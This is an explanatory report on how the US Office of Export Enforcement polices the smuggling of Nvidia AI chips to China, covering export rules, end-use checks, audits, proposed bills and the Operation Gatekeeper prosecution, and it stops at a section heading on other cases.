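# The US Office of Export Enforcement and the smuggling of AI chips to China

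## The office, its legal powers and the chip rules it enforces

The Office of Export Enforcement (OEE) is the investigative arm of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that controls and licenses exports with both civilian and military uses. OEE's special agents are armed federal officers who investigate breaches of the rules for those exports, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR cover machine tools, aircraft parts, software and chemicals. Since October 2022 they have also covered the processors used to train and run large AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of these processors. For enforcement purposes, an advanced AI chip is a processor above the performance thresholds in the EAR, such as Nvidia's H100. Exporting one, or a server that contains one, requires a licence.

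Sending such a chip to China without a licence is illegal, so smugglers depend on diversion, which means sending a controlled item to a user, use or country other than the one declared or allowed. The goods usually pass through a third country. This transshipment is common in world trade and is lawful unless it evades a control, so the arrival of servers in Malaysia or Singapore does not by itself prove smuggling.

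### Origins and place in government

American peacetime export controls took their modern form in the Export Control Act of 1949, which Congress aimed at the Soviet bloc. Commerce's enforcement staff later worked inside the International Trade Administration, which mainly promotes American exports. AllGov's *Bureau of Industry and Security* recounts that the government moved licensing and enforcement out of that agency in 1987 and into a separate export administration, which took the name BIS in 2002. The statute underlying the controls lapsed in 1994, and except during a brief revival, presidents kept the controls in force by emergency order. In those years, the US Marshals Service had to deputise OEE agents to give them police powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) ended that arrangement and gave both the controls and the agents a permanent basis in law.

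A director runs OEE and reports to the assistant secretary for export enforcement, a political appointee. The assistant secretary reports to the under secretary who heads BIS, a post Jeffrey Kessler held in November 2026.

Licensing staff in a separate part of BIS decide, together with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, whether a proposed sale may go ahead. They handled about 30,500 applications in 2025, according to the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025. OEE typically deals with sales where nobody applied for a license or the applicant lied.

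Two larger agencies, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations, can investigate the same shipments as OEE. The FBI tends to become involved through its counterintelligence work. Homeland Security Investigations, part of the Department of Homeland Security, also enforces customs and arms-export law and works closely with the border officers who control the ports. OEE is more specialised and has direct access to the Bureau of Industry and Security's licensing files. The agencies often share cases. OEE, for example, co-led the investigation in the case charged in March 2026 over Super Micro servers allegedly smuggled to China. None of the three agencies can bring criminal charges, so OEE refers its evidence to Justice Department prosecutors, who decide whether to do so.

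Chips are only part of the office's workload. The convictions BIS lists for the year to September 2025 include cases involving firearms bound for Mexico, aircraft parts for Venezuela and a machine tool for Russia.

### Powers and penalties

ECRA gives the agents most of the powers of an ordinary police force. They may search and inspect goods, demand business records, subpoena witnesses, run undercover operations, execute warrants and make arrests. They may also detain a shipment while they check it, or seize it if they believe the export is illegal.

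Most matters never reach a court. OEE can close a case without a fine by sending a warning letter that says it believes the company broke the rules. A denial order is far more severe. It bars a person or company from any part in exports under the EAR and bars everyone else from supplying them with controlled American goods. BIS can issue a temporary denial order without notice to stop an imminent violation. It can also deny export privileges for up to ten years after a conviction. BIS reported 455 warning letters, 705 detentions, 232 seizures and 29 post-conviction denial orders in fiscal year 2025. Those figures cover every kind of export, so they don't show how much of the effort went into chips.

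Each wilful violation carries a maximum criminal penalty of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026), a legal commentary on prosecutions over foreign-made goods. Attempts and conspiracies carry the same maximum.

An administrative penalty is a civil fine that BIS imposes itself, without a criminal court. The maximum for each violation is either a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed sum, which is adjusted for inflation, was about $374,000 in 2025. For a server sold at $300,000, the maximum would therefore be $600,000. In February 2026, the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials paid exactly twice the value of its transactions, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Bills pending in Congress could raise the fines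 further, according to *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

BIS can also prove its case more easily than a prosecutor can, because it has to meet only the civil standard of proof and, for many violations, does not have to show that the exporter knew anything was wrong.

### The Entity List

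The Entity List is the BIS list of foreign parties that may not receive specified US items without a licence, which is usually refused. ECRA authorises the government to list foreign persons it considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. Each entry gives the party's name, the items that need a licence and the policy for reviewing applications. For most Chinese technology companies on the list, the licence requirement covers everything subject to the EAR, including items that would otherwise need no licence.

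The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List, though OEE's investigations can supply the evidence. Its members come from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee needs specific facts giving reasonable cause to believe that a party has acted against US security or foreign policy interests, or may well do so. Adding a name takes a majority vote, and removing one takes a unanimous vote. Listing requires no judge or conviction, so it is much quicker than prosecution when the agencies agree, but one department's reluctance or a wider diplomatic bargain can keep a company off the list. Miller & Chevalier counted 143 additions between March and October 2025 and none in the first half of 2026.

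A listing applies only to the party it names, so a listed company can buy through a subsidiary with a different name. BIS tried to close that gap on 30 September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company that listed parties own by 50 per cent or more. The administration suspended the rule within two months, during trade negotiations with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, and exporters had been preparing for the rule's return, but *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) prolonged it until 10 January 2027. As of early December 2026, majority ownership by a listed company is a warning sign that an exporter should investigate, but it does not by itself trigger the listing's restrictions.

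### The chip rules since 2022

The first controls on AI chips came on 7 October 2022 and covered advanced computing chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). The 2022 test for a controlled chip combined its computing speed with the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling versions with slower connections, the A800 and H800, in China.

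BIS closed that loophole on 17 October 2023. The revised test relies mainly on total processing performance, or TPP, which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, giving it a TPP of around 15,800, above the main threshold of 4,800. The 2023 rules also require a licence for these chips if the company receiving them is headquartered in China or has a Chinese ultimate parent, wherever it takes delivery.

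Nvidia then designed the H20, which fell below the 2023 thresholds. The Trump administration restricted it in April 2025, and a few months later agreed to license sales in return for a share of the revenue.

The Biden administration published a much broader rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025. It sorted the world into three tiers, with near-free access for close allies and a presumption of refusal for China. Exporters had until 15 May to comply, but two days before that deadline BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. BIS left the text in the regulations for another 18 months, and some exporters were unsure what still applied. In May 2026 BIS reminded them that the older requirements were still in force, including the one for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

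In January 2026 BIS loosened its policy on direct sales to China. It had presumed refusal, but it now reviews applications case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which is more powerful than the H100, provided that the exporter meets conditions on security, testing and supply. Exporters still need a licence, so an unlicensed sale remains an offence even where BIS might have approved it.

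The latest change to the chip rules is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which took effect on 19 November 2026. Days earlier, the investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company and the subject of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), had made the chip trade's weak points front-page news. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, on the ground that diversion is unusually likely there. Its text uses the term "Super Intelligence" chips, following an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence". Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, which *US curbs China's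 remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. Unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

### A server from Texas to Shenzhen

Suppose a dealer in Texas sells a server with eight H100 chips to a shell company in Kuala Lumpur that has a rented address and one director. The director has the crate relabelled and forwards it to a buyer in Shenzhen, though nobody has applied for a licence.

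The shipment from Texas is the first violation. Since 19 November 2026, any export of this server to a Malaysian company has needed a licence, unless the American exemption applies. Before that date, a sale to a genuine Malaysian user needed no licence, and the case would have depended on what the dealer knew. The EAR treat goods that only pass through a country as an export to their final destination, so a dealer who knew the server was going on to Shenzhen was exporting to China.

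Exporters declare the final recipient in an electronic filing to the government. A dealer who knowingly names a shell company instead makes a false statement, which is a separate offence whether or not the export also broke the licensing rules.

Shipping the server from Malaysia to China is a reexport under the EAR and needs its own licence, because the server remains under American jurisdiction abroad. The director in Kuala Lumpur can face US charges without ever having been to the United States. Showing that the server was made in Taiwan would not help, because the foreign direct product rules extend the EAR to certain goods made abroad with American technology. The Shenzhen buyer's role in ordering the server and arranging the deception can amount to conspiracy or to causing the violation. A technician who later repairs the server, knowing how it arrived, breaks a further rule against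 servicing illegally exported goods.

To convict anyone under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), prosecutors must prove wilfulness, which courts generally take to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. A dealer whom a shell company fully deceived has therefore committed no crime. The defendant need not have known which regulation applied or what total processing performance (TPP) is. Juries can infer knowledge of illegality from coded messages, invented end users or instructions to remove serial numbers, and deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowing it.

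That dealer may still owe a fine. For administrative purposes the EAR define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, and BIS can infer it from a conscious disregard of warning signs. When BIS penalised the design-software company Cadence in 2025, it alleged that the company had "reason to know" its customer was an alias for a listed Chinese military university. The November rule goes further for Malaysia by requiring the dealer to have a licence, so shipping without one is a violation even if the dealer believed every document. Investigators therefore no longer have to prove the dealer's knowledge, which had been the hardest thing to prove about the first leg, at least in a civil case. The rule also gives smugglers a reason to pose as subsidiaries of American companies.

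### Renting the same server from China

If a data centre in Malaysia lawfully acquires a server with eight H100s and rents it over the internet to a company in Shenzhen, the Chinese company gets the use of the chips while they stay in Malaysia.

This was generally legal until November 2026. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chips were the controlled item, and a customer who only sent in data and received results had not imported any. However, BIS warned in May 2025 that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that the chips would train AI models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

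The new rule controls the hardware and leaves rental itself outside the EAR. It requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if the party doing so knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million TPP in total. The rule can also cover chips already installed, because the EAR count a change of use within a country as a transfer. A Malaysian operator that bought its servers for local banks therefore needs a licence if it later uses them for Chinese customers on that scale, even though the servers have not moved.

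Eight H100s come to about 127,000 TPP, roughly 1 per cent of the threshold, so the Shenzhen company may go on renting its one server. An operator would need to supply Chinese customers with about 95 such servers, or some 760 H100s, before the rule applied. The rule adds up "linked data centers", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so splitting the servers between buildings does not avoid the threshold if the sites are networked to work as one. Several unconnected sites, each below the threshold, appear to remain lawful. The rule exempts systems of any size that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media.

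Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier data centres with Chinese remote customers "contestable", and the older BIS opinions give those operators an obvious defence for their past conduct. OEE also needs different evidence to enforce the new control. An agent can find a smuggled server by its serial number, but proving a breach of the remote-access rule takes customer contracts, ownership records and usage logs, most of them held by companies outside the United States.

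## How suspect shipments are found, and how many are missed

Before agents can prove anything about a server like the one sent from Texas to Shenzhen, somebody has to notice it.

Export filings are the largest pool of leads. Specialists in the Office of Enforcement Analysis, a sister office of OEE, search them alongside licence files and intelligence reports. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which examined the controls on Russia and Belarus, found that the specialists did much of this by hand in fiscal 2022 and 2023. They ran queries in separate systems and tracked the results in spreadsheets, and no software alerted them to risky shipments.

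The filings cover only goods leaving the United States. A server assembled in Taiwan, shipped straight to Malaysia and then sent on to China creates no US filing on either trip, even though the EAR apply to it. For those trips, investigators depend on company records such as purchase orders, payment details and lists of serial numbers.

Other leads come from employees, competitors and companies that report their own violations. Intelligence agencies supply some names, and a few leads are public. A New York Times report, summarised by the Washington think tank FDD (2026), described procurement documents in which the Chinese military sought Nvidia chips both before and after the controls began. Such documents show who wants the chips but rarely how the chips are shipped.

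BIS also sends leads to industry. As the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains, a "red flag letter" warns a company that one of its customers may have diverted the kind of item the company sells. A "Project Guardian" request asks companies to watch for a particular buyer or product, hold any matching order and call the local enforcement office.

### What sellers have to look for

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists eleven red flags for AI chips. Some concern the buyer's history, such as a customer that bought no advanced chips before the controls began in October 2022, or one whose purchases rose sharply afterwards. Others concern addresses, such as a home, a virtual office or premises shared with a party on the Entity List. It is also a red flag if the seller cannot find out where the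 chips will be installed or who ultimately owns the buyer. The last two are a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers, and a cloud provider that cannot confirm its users are not headquartered in China.

The shell company in Kuala Lumpur, with its rented address and single director, would raise several of these flags. Some honest customers would too, because many AI companies did not exist before October 2022. BIS therefore recommends that suppliers make further checks on new customers, including when they were incorporated and who owns them, and obtain a signed statement of who will use the chips. It also advises suppliers to visit the data centre or hire an independent auditor, and to examine sites of 10 megawatts or more more closely, since that is enough power to run several hundred eight-chip H100 servers.

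A seller who avoids asking where goods are going can still be treated as knowing, because the EAR's definition of knowledge covers wilful avoidance of the facts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, the general "Know Your Customer" guidance in the EAR, calls such avoidance "self-blinding" and gives the example of a company that tells its sales staff to keep customers from discussing the real destination. One employee's knowledge can also count as the company's. BIS would usually treat a policy of avoiding bad news as an aggravating factor when it sets a penalty.

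A seller that sees no red flag may rely on the customer's account without investigating it. Once a flag appears, the seller must inquire, and if it cannot explain the flag, it should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS. A smuggler with a convincing website, a real lease and a plausible business plan may never trigger the duty to inquire.

In a March 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren applied the self-blinding passage to Nvidia, arguing that the company could not outsource its due diligence. Their main evidence was that Nvidia had failed to stop the alleged Super Micro diversion, which is weaker than evidence that it chose not to look. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, who may know far more about the final buyer. *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* (Dent, 2026) notes that by October US officials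 had reportedly identified gaps in Nvidia's due diligence.

Sellers also depend on the government for current information. Because additions to the Entity List had halted, a seller who screened a new front company against the list would find nothing. Warren criticised the halt in a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Powers (2026) adds in *Mind the Gap* that Commerce has engaged less with industry while emphasising enforcement.

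### An end-use check, step by step

In an end-use check, a US official visits a foreign buyer to confirm who has the goods and what they are for. Before the visit, a specialist in Washington picks a transaction, gets a supervisor's approval, and asks the exporter for the invoice, shipping documents and product details.

American officials have no power to search premises abroad, so they notify the host government or the company and arrange a visit through the embassy. This also warns the buyer. In China the commerce ministry takes part in the arrangements and for years could stall them. Under a policy change BIS made in October 2022, if a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can put the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes exports to that buyer harder. After another 60 days, it can move the buyer to the Entity List. Kurland (2024), then a senior BIS enforcement official, testified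 that BIS added 31 parties in China to the Unverified List in 2023 for failing to schedule checks on time.

Most visits are made by an Export Control Officer, a BIS officer posted at a US embassy or consulate. The officer asks to see the goods, checks their model and serial numbers against the exporter's papers, and asks how the buyer uses them. The chips may be missing from a server even if the label on its case matches, and prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the defendants prepared dummy servers for inspectors. A genuine server can also be moved elsewhere the day after the visit.

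The officer then recommends one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the buyer is complying, and "unfavourable" means there are signs of a violation. "Unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the buyer had no office at the address. After an unfavourable rating, the specialist should put the buyer on an internal watch list and open a lead for OEE's agents.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, 54 of them before shipment and 1,786 after. BIS normally does pre-shipment checks when someone applies for a licence, so the November 2026 licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries gives it an opportunity to visit buyers before goods are shipped.

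Export Control Officers carried out about 88 per cent of the year's checks, or roughly 1,620. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* lists eleven positions, including two in Beijing and one in Singapore, plus an analyst in Ottawa. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler put the number of officers at 12 in June 2025 (Axios, 2025). Each officer averaged 135 to 147 checks, nearly three a week, and many had to travel to do them. Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025) notes that one officer often covers several countries and that dozens of countries have none.

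The reported number of overseas staff has since grown. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, put the number of enforcement officials stationed abroad at 25 in July 2026 and asked Congress for money to raise it to 65. That category may include people other than Export Control Officers, so dividing the 2025 workload by 25 would not give a reliable figure for the workload per officer.

The annual report includes no figure for checks on AI chips, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether officers inspected a dozen AI servers or a thousand.

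### What the auditors found

The Inspector General's Russia audit found that the specialists who chose the targets had no common method. Most of the eight interviewed did not mention using BIS's targeting guidelines, and one did not know them. One searched 12 months of transactions, while another went back five years. Of the 157 checks the auditors examined, 111 lacked supporting records in the case system. Staff could not find any supporting documents for seven checks, not even the officer's trip report.

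Staff also followed up inconsistently. Of 38 unfavourable checks, seven produced no investigative lead. After 94 unverified checks, staff never put 15 of the buyers on the watch list and added another 19 only after the auditors asked. BIS replied that almost 20 per cent of the Russia-related checks had ended in an unfavourable or unverified rating, which it took as evidence that the checks worked. However, under 6 per cent found signs of a violation. An unverified rating may mean that the buyer is a front company, or only that nobody was there when the inspectors visited.

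A second report, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), covered 642 post-shipment checks that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong between fiscal 2020 and 2024. Staff had left 99 of them open, including 23 that officers had never carried out. Half of the other 76 had stayed open for more than a year. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. BIS accepted the recommendations but rejected the overall finding that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of its work.

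The auditors also calculated that BIS selected about one in 10,000 exports to China and Hong Kong for a check in fiscal 2024. That ratio is less alarming than it sounds because most exports are harmless goods or fall outside BIS's jurisdiction, as BIS pointed out about a similar comparison in the Russia audit. The larger difficulty for AI chips is that smugglers declare a buyer in Malaysia or Singapore, so even perfect checks inside China would miss most of them.

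The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, found a different weakness when it reviewed firearms exports. Staff of the International Trade Administration, which promotes exports, carry out some of BIS's checks. An employee may introduce an exporter to a foreign distributor and later have to inspect that distributor. Neither agency had guidance on separating the two duties. The same conflict could arise with a server distributor.

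### What partner governments add

Other governments can police the parts of the route that American filings don't cover. Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit and at least 30 days' notice to export or transship high-performance AI chips of American origin, or to move them through the country. A smuggler who sends a server on to China without a permit breaks Malaysian law as well as American law, so local officers can act without waiting for US authorities. Customs officers still have to detect shipments with false labels.

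Taiwan, where manufacturers assemble many of the world's AI servers, added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its own export blacklist in June 2025. Taiwanese suppliers now need a permit to sell them controlled goods, but the requirement helps little if the order comes from an unknown intermediary.

Since 2023, the United States has shared information on export cases with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom through a group called the Export Enforcement Five. The group can help trace payments and company owners, but none of the Southeast Asian countries in the main chip cases belongs to it.

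The US government has begun to press those countries directly. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, recent trade agreements require several partners to align with US controls and cooperate on enforcement. In the November 2026 rule on remote access, the bureau also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. Such threats may win cooperation, but they also give governments a reason to play down the diversion they find.

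### How many chips get through

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so estimates start from the shipments that came to light. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, a range quoted in a letter from the Office of Rep. Amo (2026). The think tank extrapolated from press reports, resellers' accounts and confirmed cases, and its median estimate was about 140,000. The estimate could be too high because resellers may exaggerate their stock and two reports may describe the same servers, or too low because successful smuggling leaves no confirmed case. The range is too wide to show whether enforcement is improving.

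The Financial Times, counting value over a shorter period, reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced processors had reached China in the three months after the Trump administration tightened the controls. Its reporters used sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who knew about the deals. They found that a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips sold for about $490,000, a price at which $1 billion would buy some 16,000 chips. The tally misses sellers whose paperwork the reporters never saw, and a contract does not prove delivery. Multiplying the tally by four could overstate the annual total, because buyers may have rushed to order when the rules changed.

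The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the conspiracy alleged in the 2026 Super Micro indictment as one to export $2.5 billion of servers to China. Banks and Warren cited $510 million, which covers shipments over a few weeks in the spring of 2025. If the servers cost $300,000 each, $2.5 billion would buy about 8,300 of them, or 67,000 chips. These allegations concern one network and have not been tested in court. The period also overlaps with the Financial Times's count, so the two totals cannot simply be added.

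None of this evidence gives a detection rate. But if the indictment is right, the lower end of the think tank's range is hard to believe, because one network handled goods worth more than twice what the Financial Times could document for the whole market in three months.

### Nvidia's account

Nvidia spent much of 2025 disputing that diversion was happening. In April the AI developer Anthropic, which favoured tighter controls, wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in prosthetic baby bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson dismissed these accounts as "tall tales". In May Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and pointed out that one of the company's systems weighed nearly two tons. That is too heavy to carry in a suitcase, but the main smuggling cases involve air freight and false paperwork. Singapore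 was already investigating suspected diversion when Huang spoke, as Banks and Warren noted in their letter.

In July Nvidia told the Financial Times that building data centres from smuggled products was a losing proposition, because the company provided service and support only for authorised products.

Huang gave the Senate Banking Committee a different answer on 3 December 2026: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). When Warren accused him of misleading the public, Huang replied that his earlier denial was not a lie, because he believed that Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation, had not diverted chips. His explanation addressed only one customer, but his remark in May 2025 had covered all diversion.

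Huang also testified that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would divert them. Even if that is true, it does not settle the company's civil liability, because deliberately avoiding evidence of diversion is no defence. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after an inspection raised concerns, and what the company knew before then matters more to its liability than Huang's current beliefs.

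### Two bills to improve detection

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would allow advanced chips to be exported only if they had a way to verify their location. Sellers would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved somewhere it should not be or that someone had tampered with it.

One method of checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip answers using a secret key, and the computer times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, and a round trip between them takes at least 25 milliseconds, so a server moved to Shenzhen could not reply fast enough to appear to be in Malaysia,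 whatever software it ran. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because network congestion can also cause it.

Location checks would replace some of OEE's visits with a signal that arrives soon after a server moves, and they would cover countries that have no Export Control Officer. A smuggler could keep the server offline, and an investigator would know that it had stopped responding but not where it was. If someone extracted the chip's secret key, another machine near Kuala Lumpur could answer in the chip's place. The checks also would do nothing about a Chinese customer who rents chips that stay in Malaysia.

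Nvidia has mainly objected to mandatory controls built into the chip, which it says hackers could exploit and foreign customers would distrust. The concern about customers gained some support in July 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged backdoors in the H20. Nvidia has since developed its own system, Fleet Intelligence, which Huang told the senators helps to detect smuggling. When the company introduced the software in late 2025, installation was optional, and a smuggler would have no reason to install it.

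The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, from Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner, would instead pay people who report violations. A whistleblower whose information led to a fine could receive 10 to 30 per cent of it, with protection against retaliation. For a $95 million penalty like Cadence's, the award would be between $9.5 million and $28.5 million. Bookkeepers, warehouse staff and technicians see evidence that doesn't appear in export filings or during announced visits, such as a second set of invoices or a crate of removed labels.

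Large rewards would also attract weak tips, and BIS would need staff to sort them. Some employees might go straight to the government instead of warning their own compliance department. The people with the best evidence often live in Malaysia, Singapore or China, where American protections against retaliation do little to help them. A small shell company may also have no money left to pay the fine that funds the reward.

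The Congress considering both bills ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then.

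## How investigations become prosecutions and fines

After a tip, an export filing or a failed inspection leads OEE's agents to a shipment, they have to gather evidence. They can usually establish from BIS records that the goods needed a licence and that nobody had one. To prove wilfulness, they rely on messages, payments, labels and witnesses.

An agent can open a court case by swearing to a complaint, a statement of facts that a judge must find sufficient for an arrest. Prosecutors then usually take the evidence to a grand jury, which can issue an indictment. Neither a complaint nor an indictment is a finding of guilt. In chip cases, prosecutors from a local US attorney's office often work with specialists from the Justice Department's National Security Division.

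The Justice and Commerce departments created the Disruptive Technology Strike Force in February 2023 to make this cooperation routine. It placed agents from OEE, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations in standing teams with prosecutors in a dozen or so cities, supported by analysts in Washington. It added no offences or powers. It is unclear whether the Strike Force still operates as a distinct body. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, which announced the best-documented chip case in December 2025, credits OEE's Dallas office, Homeland Security Investigations and two FBI offices but does not mention the Strike Force.

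### Operation Gatekeeper

That case, Operation Gatekeeper, began with Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman who bought chips through a shell company called Hao Global. The Wire China, drawing on Hsu's plea agreement, reports that he agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from the computer maker Lenovo for about $160 million. The first purchase, in October 2024, was 60 baseboards (circuit boards that each link up to eight chips) for $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was American, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina, took them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

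In January 2025 a Hong Kong logistics company, Fortune Global, wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same sum as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 more baseboards, this time naming an AI company in Thailand as the user. BIS agents stopped the first part of that order in Atlanta in February. CyberScoop reports that the shipping information was wrong and misclassified the goods. Nothing in the court documents suggests that Lenovo took part, and the company says Hsu falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances.

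After Atlanta, the network used warehouses around New York, where workers covered Nvidia's labels with labels for Sandkyan, an apparently invented brand. Prosecutors allege that Fanyue Gong, who owned a small technology company in New York, directed the relabelling.

According to *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), an OEE agent's sworn statement, investigators learned on 10 May 2025 that a logistics company was holding 14 pallets of Nvidia equipment at a New Jersey warehouse, with 26 more on the way. Two days later an undercover agent went there and asked a worker, in Mandarin, why they were changing the labels. The man said it was for "export purposes". The next day agents removed the goods, worth about $30 million.

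Agents also searched the government's export filings for the shipping company that normally took the pallets onward. Since March, the company had been declaring "adapter" shipments to an air freight depot near Toronto, stating that they needed no licence and leaving the classification field blank. The filings named a Colorado exporter, whose address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of it. The filings had been in the database for up to two months, but agents appear to have found them only after they knew which company to look up.

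The people waiting for the chips thought the undercover agent had stolen them, and one offered him $1 million for their return. The agents played along. Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, allegedly organised six people to inspect the goods before anyone paid. On 27 May they opened the boxes and checked the contents against an inventory, and an associate then wired the money to a Houston bank account the government had set up. When three lorries arrived the next morning, BIS agents detained the goods again. A member of the buyers' group chat told the others to dissolve it and "delete everyone".

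The ruse gave investigators evidence of what Yuan knew, which they could not have got from a pallet of relabelled chips. In the chat, a buyers' representative asked Yuan to make sure the inspectors did not mention China, and Yuan replied, "Alright." Other messages are more ambiguous. Yuan wrote that the company's answer to the authorities should be "based on the facts", and he told an employee not to put false labels on a separate batch of chips. The employee told agents that Yuan feared the labels would look suspicious, but a defence lawyer could offer a more innocent explanation.

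Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export on 10 October 2025. Agents arrested Yuan in November and Gong in December, on complaints sworn by Fox and by O'Neill (2025), another Commerce Department agent. Yuan is charged with conspiring to violate the export control statute, and Gong with conspiring to smuggle goods. Both have pleaded not guilty.

The Department of Justice says Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in transfers from China, and that the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia equipment and cash. The department's figure of $160 million covers both attempted and completed exports. Fox puts Hao Global's actual purchases at $60 million or more, and agents intercepted some of those goods, so the chips that reached China through Hsu were probably worth much less than $160 million. The court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026, and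 the maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

### The H200 decision and the Houston trial

Hours after the Justice Department announced the Gatekeeper charges, President Trump wrote on social media that Nvidia could ship H200s to vetted customers in China. In their version of the announcement that day, prosecutors in Houston had called exports of H100s and H200s to China "strictly prohibited".

The reversal gave the defence an argument. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reports that lawyers for one defendant said more information about Trump's deliberations with Nvidia and China might prove their client's innocence. In early June 2026 Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over unpublished White House material, reasoning that the president and the Justice Department together form the prosecuting arm of government. He had indicated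 that he would dismiss the case if they did not. Prosecutors replied that the communications were privileged. On 15 June, the day the trial was due to start, Hoyt withdrew the demand, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026), and postponed the trial without setting a new date.

Prosecutors answer that nobody had a licence to send these chips to China when the alleged scheme took place. That seems right in law, because a later change of policy does not normally excuse an earlier violation. White House discussions that the defendants knew nothing about also cannot have shaped what they believed in May 2025. The new policy kept the licence requirement too. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports that David Peters, the assistant secretary for export enforcement, told a House committee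 in February 2026 that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China under the new policy.

Persuading a jury may be harder, because prosecutors have to present the shipments as a threat to national security after the president decided to allow sales of the same model. Aaron Zelinsky, a former national security prosecutor, told Bloomberg Tax that the government was "sending mixed messages" about the controls. Liz Cannon, who once supervised such cases at the Justice Department, suggested calling a Commerce licensing officer to testify that Trump's comments had not changed the policy in force at the time.

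The argument is weaker in cases involving newer chips. The January 2026 policy covers chips only up to about the level of the H200, so it does little to help a defendant accused of shipping Nvidia's more powerful B200.

### The other American cases

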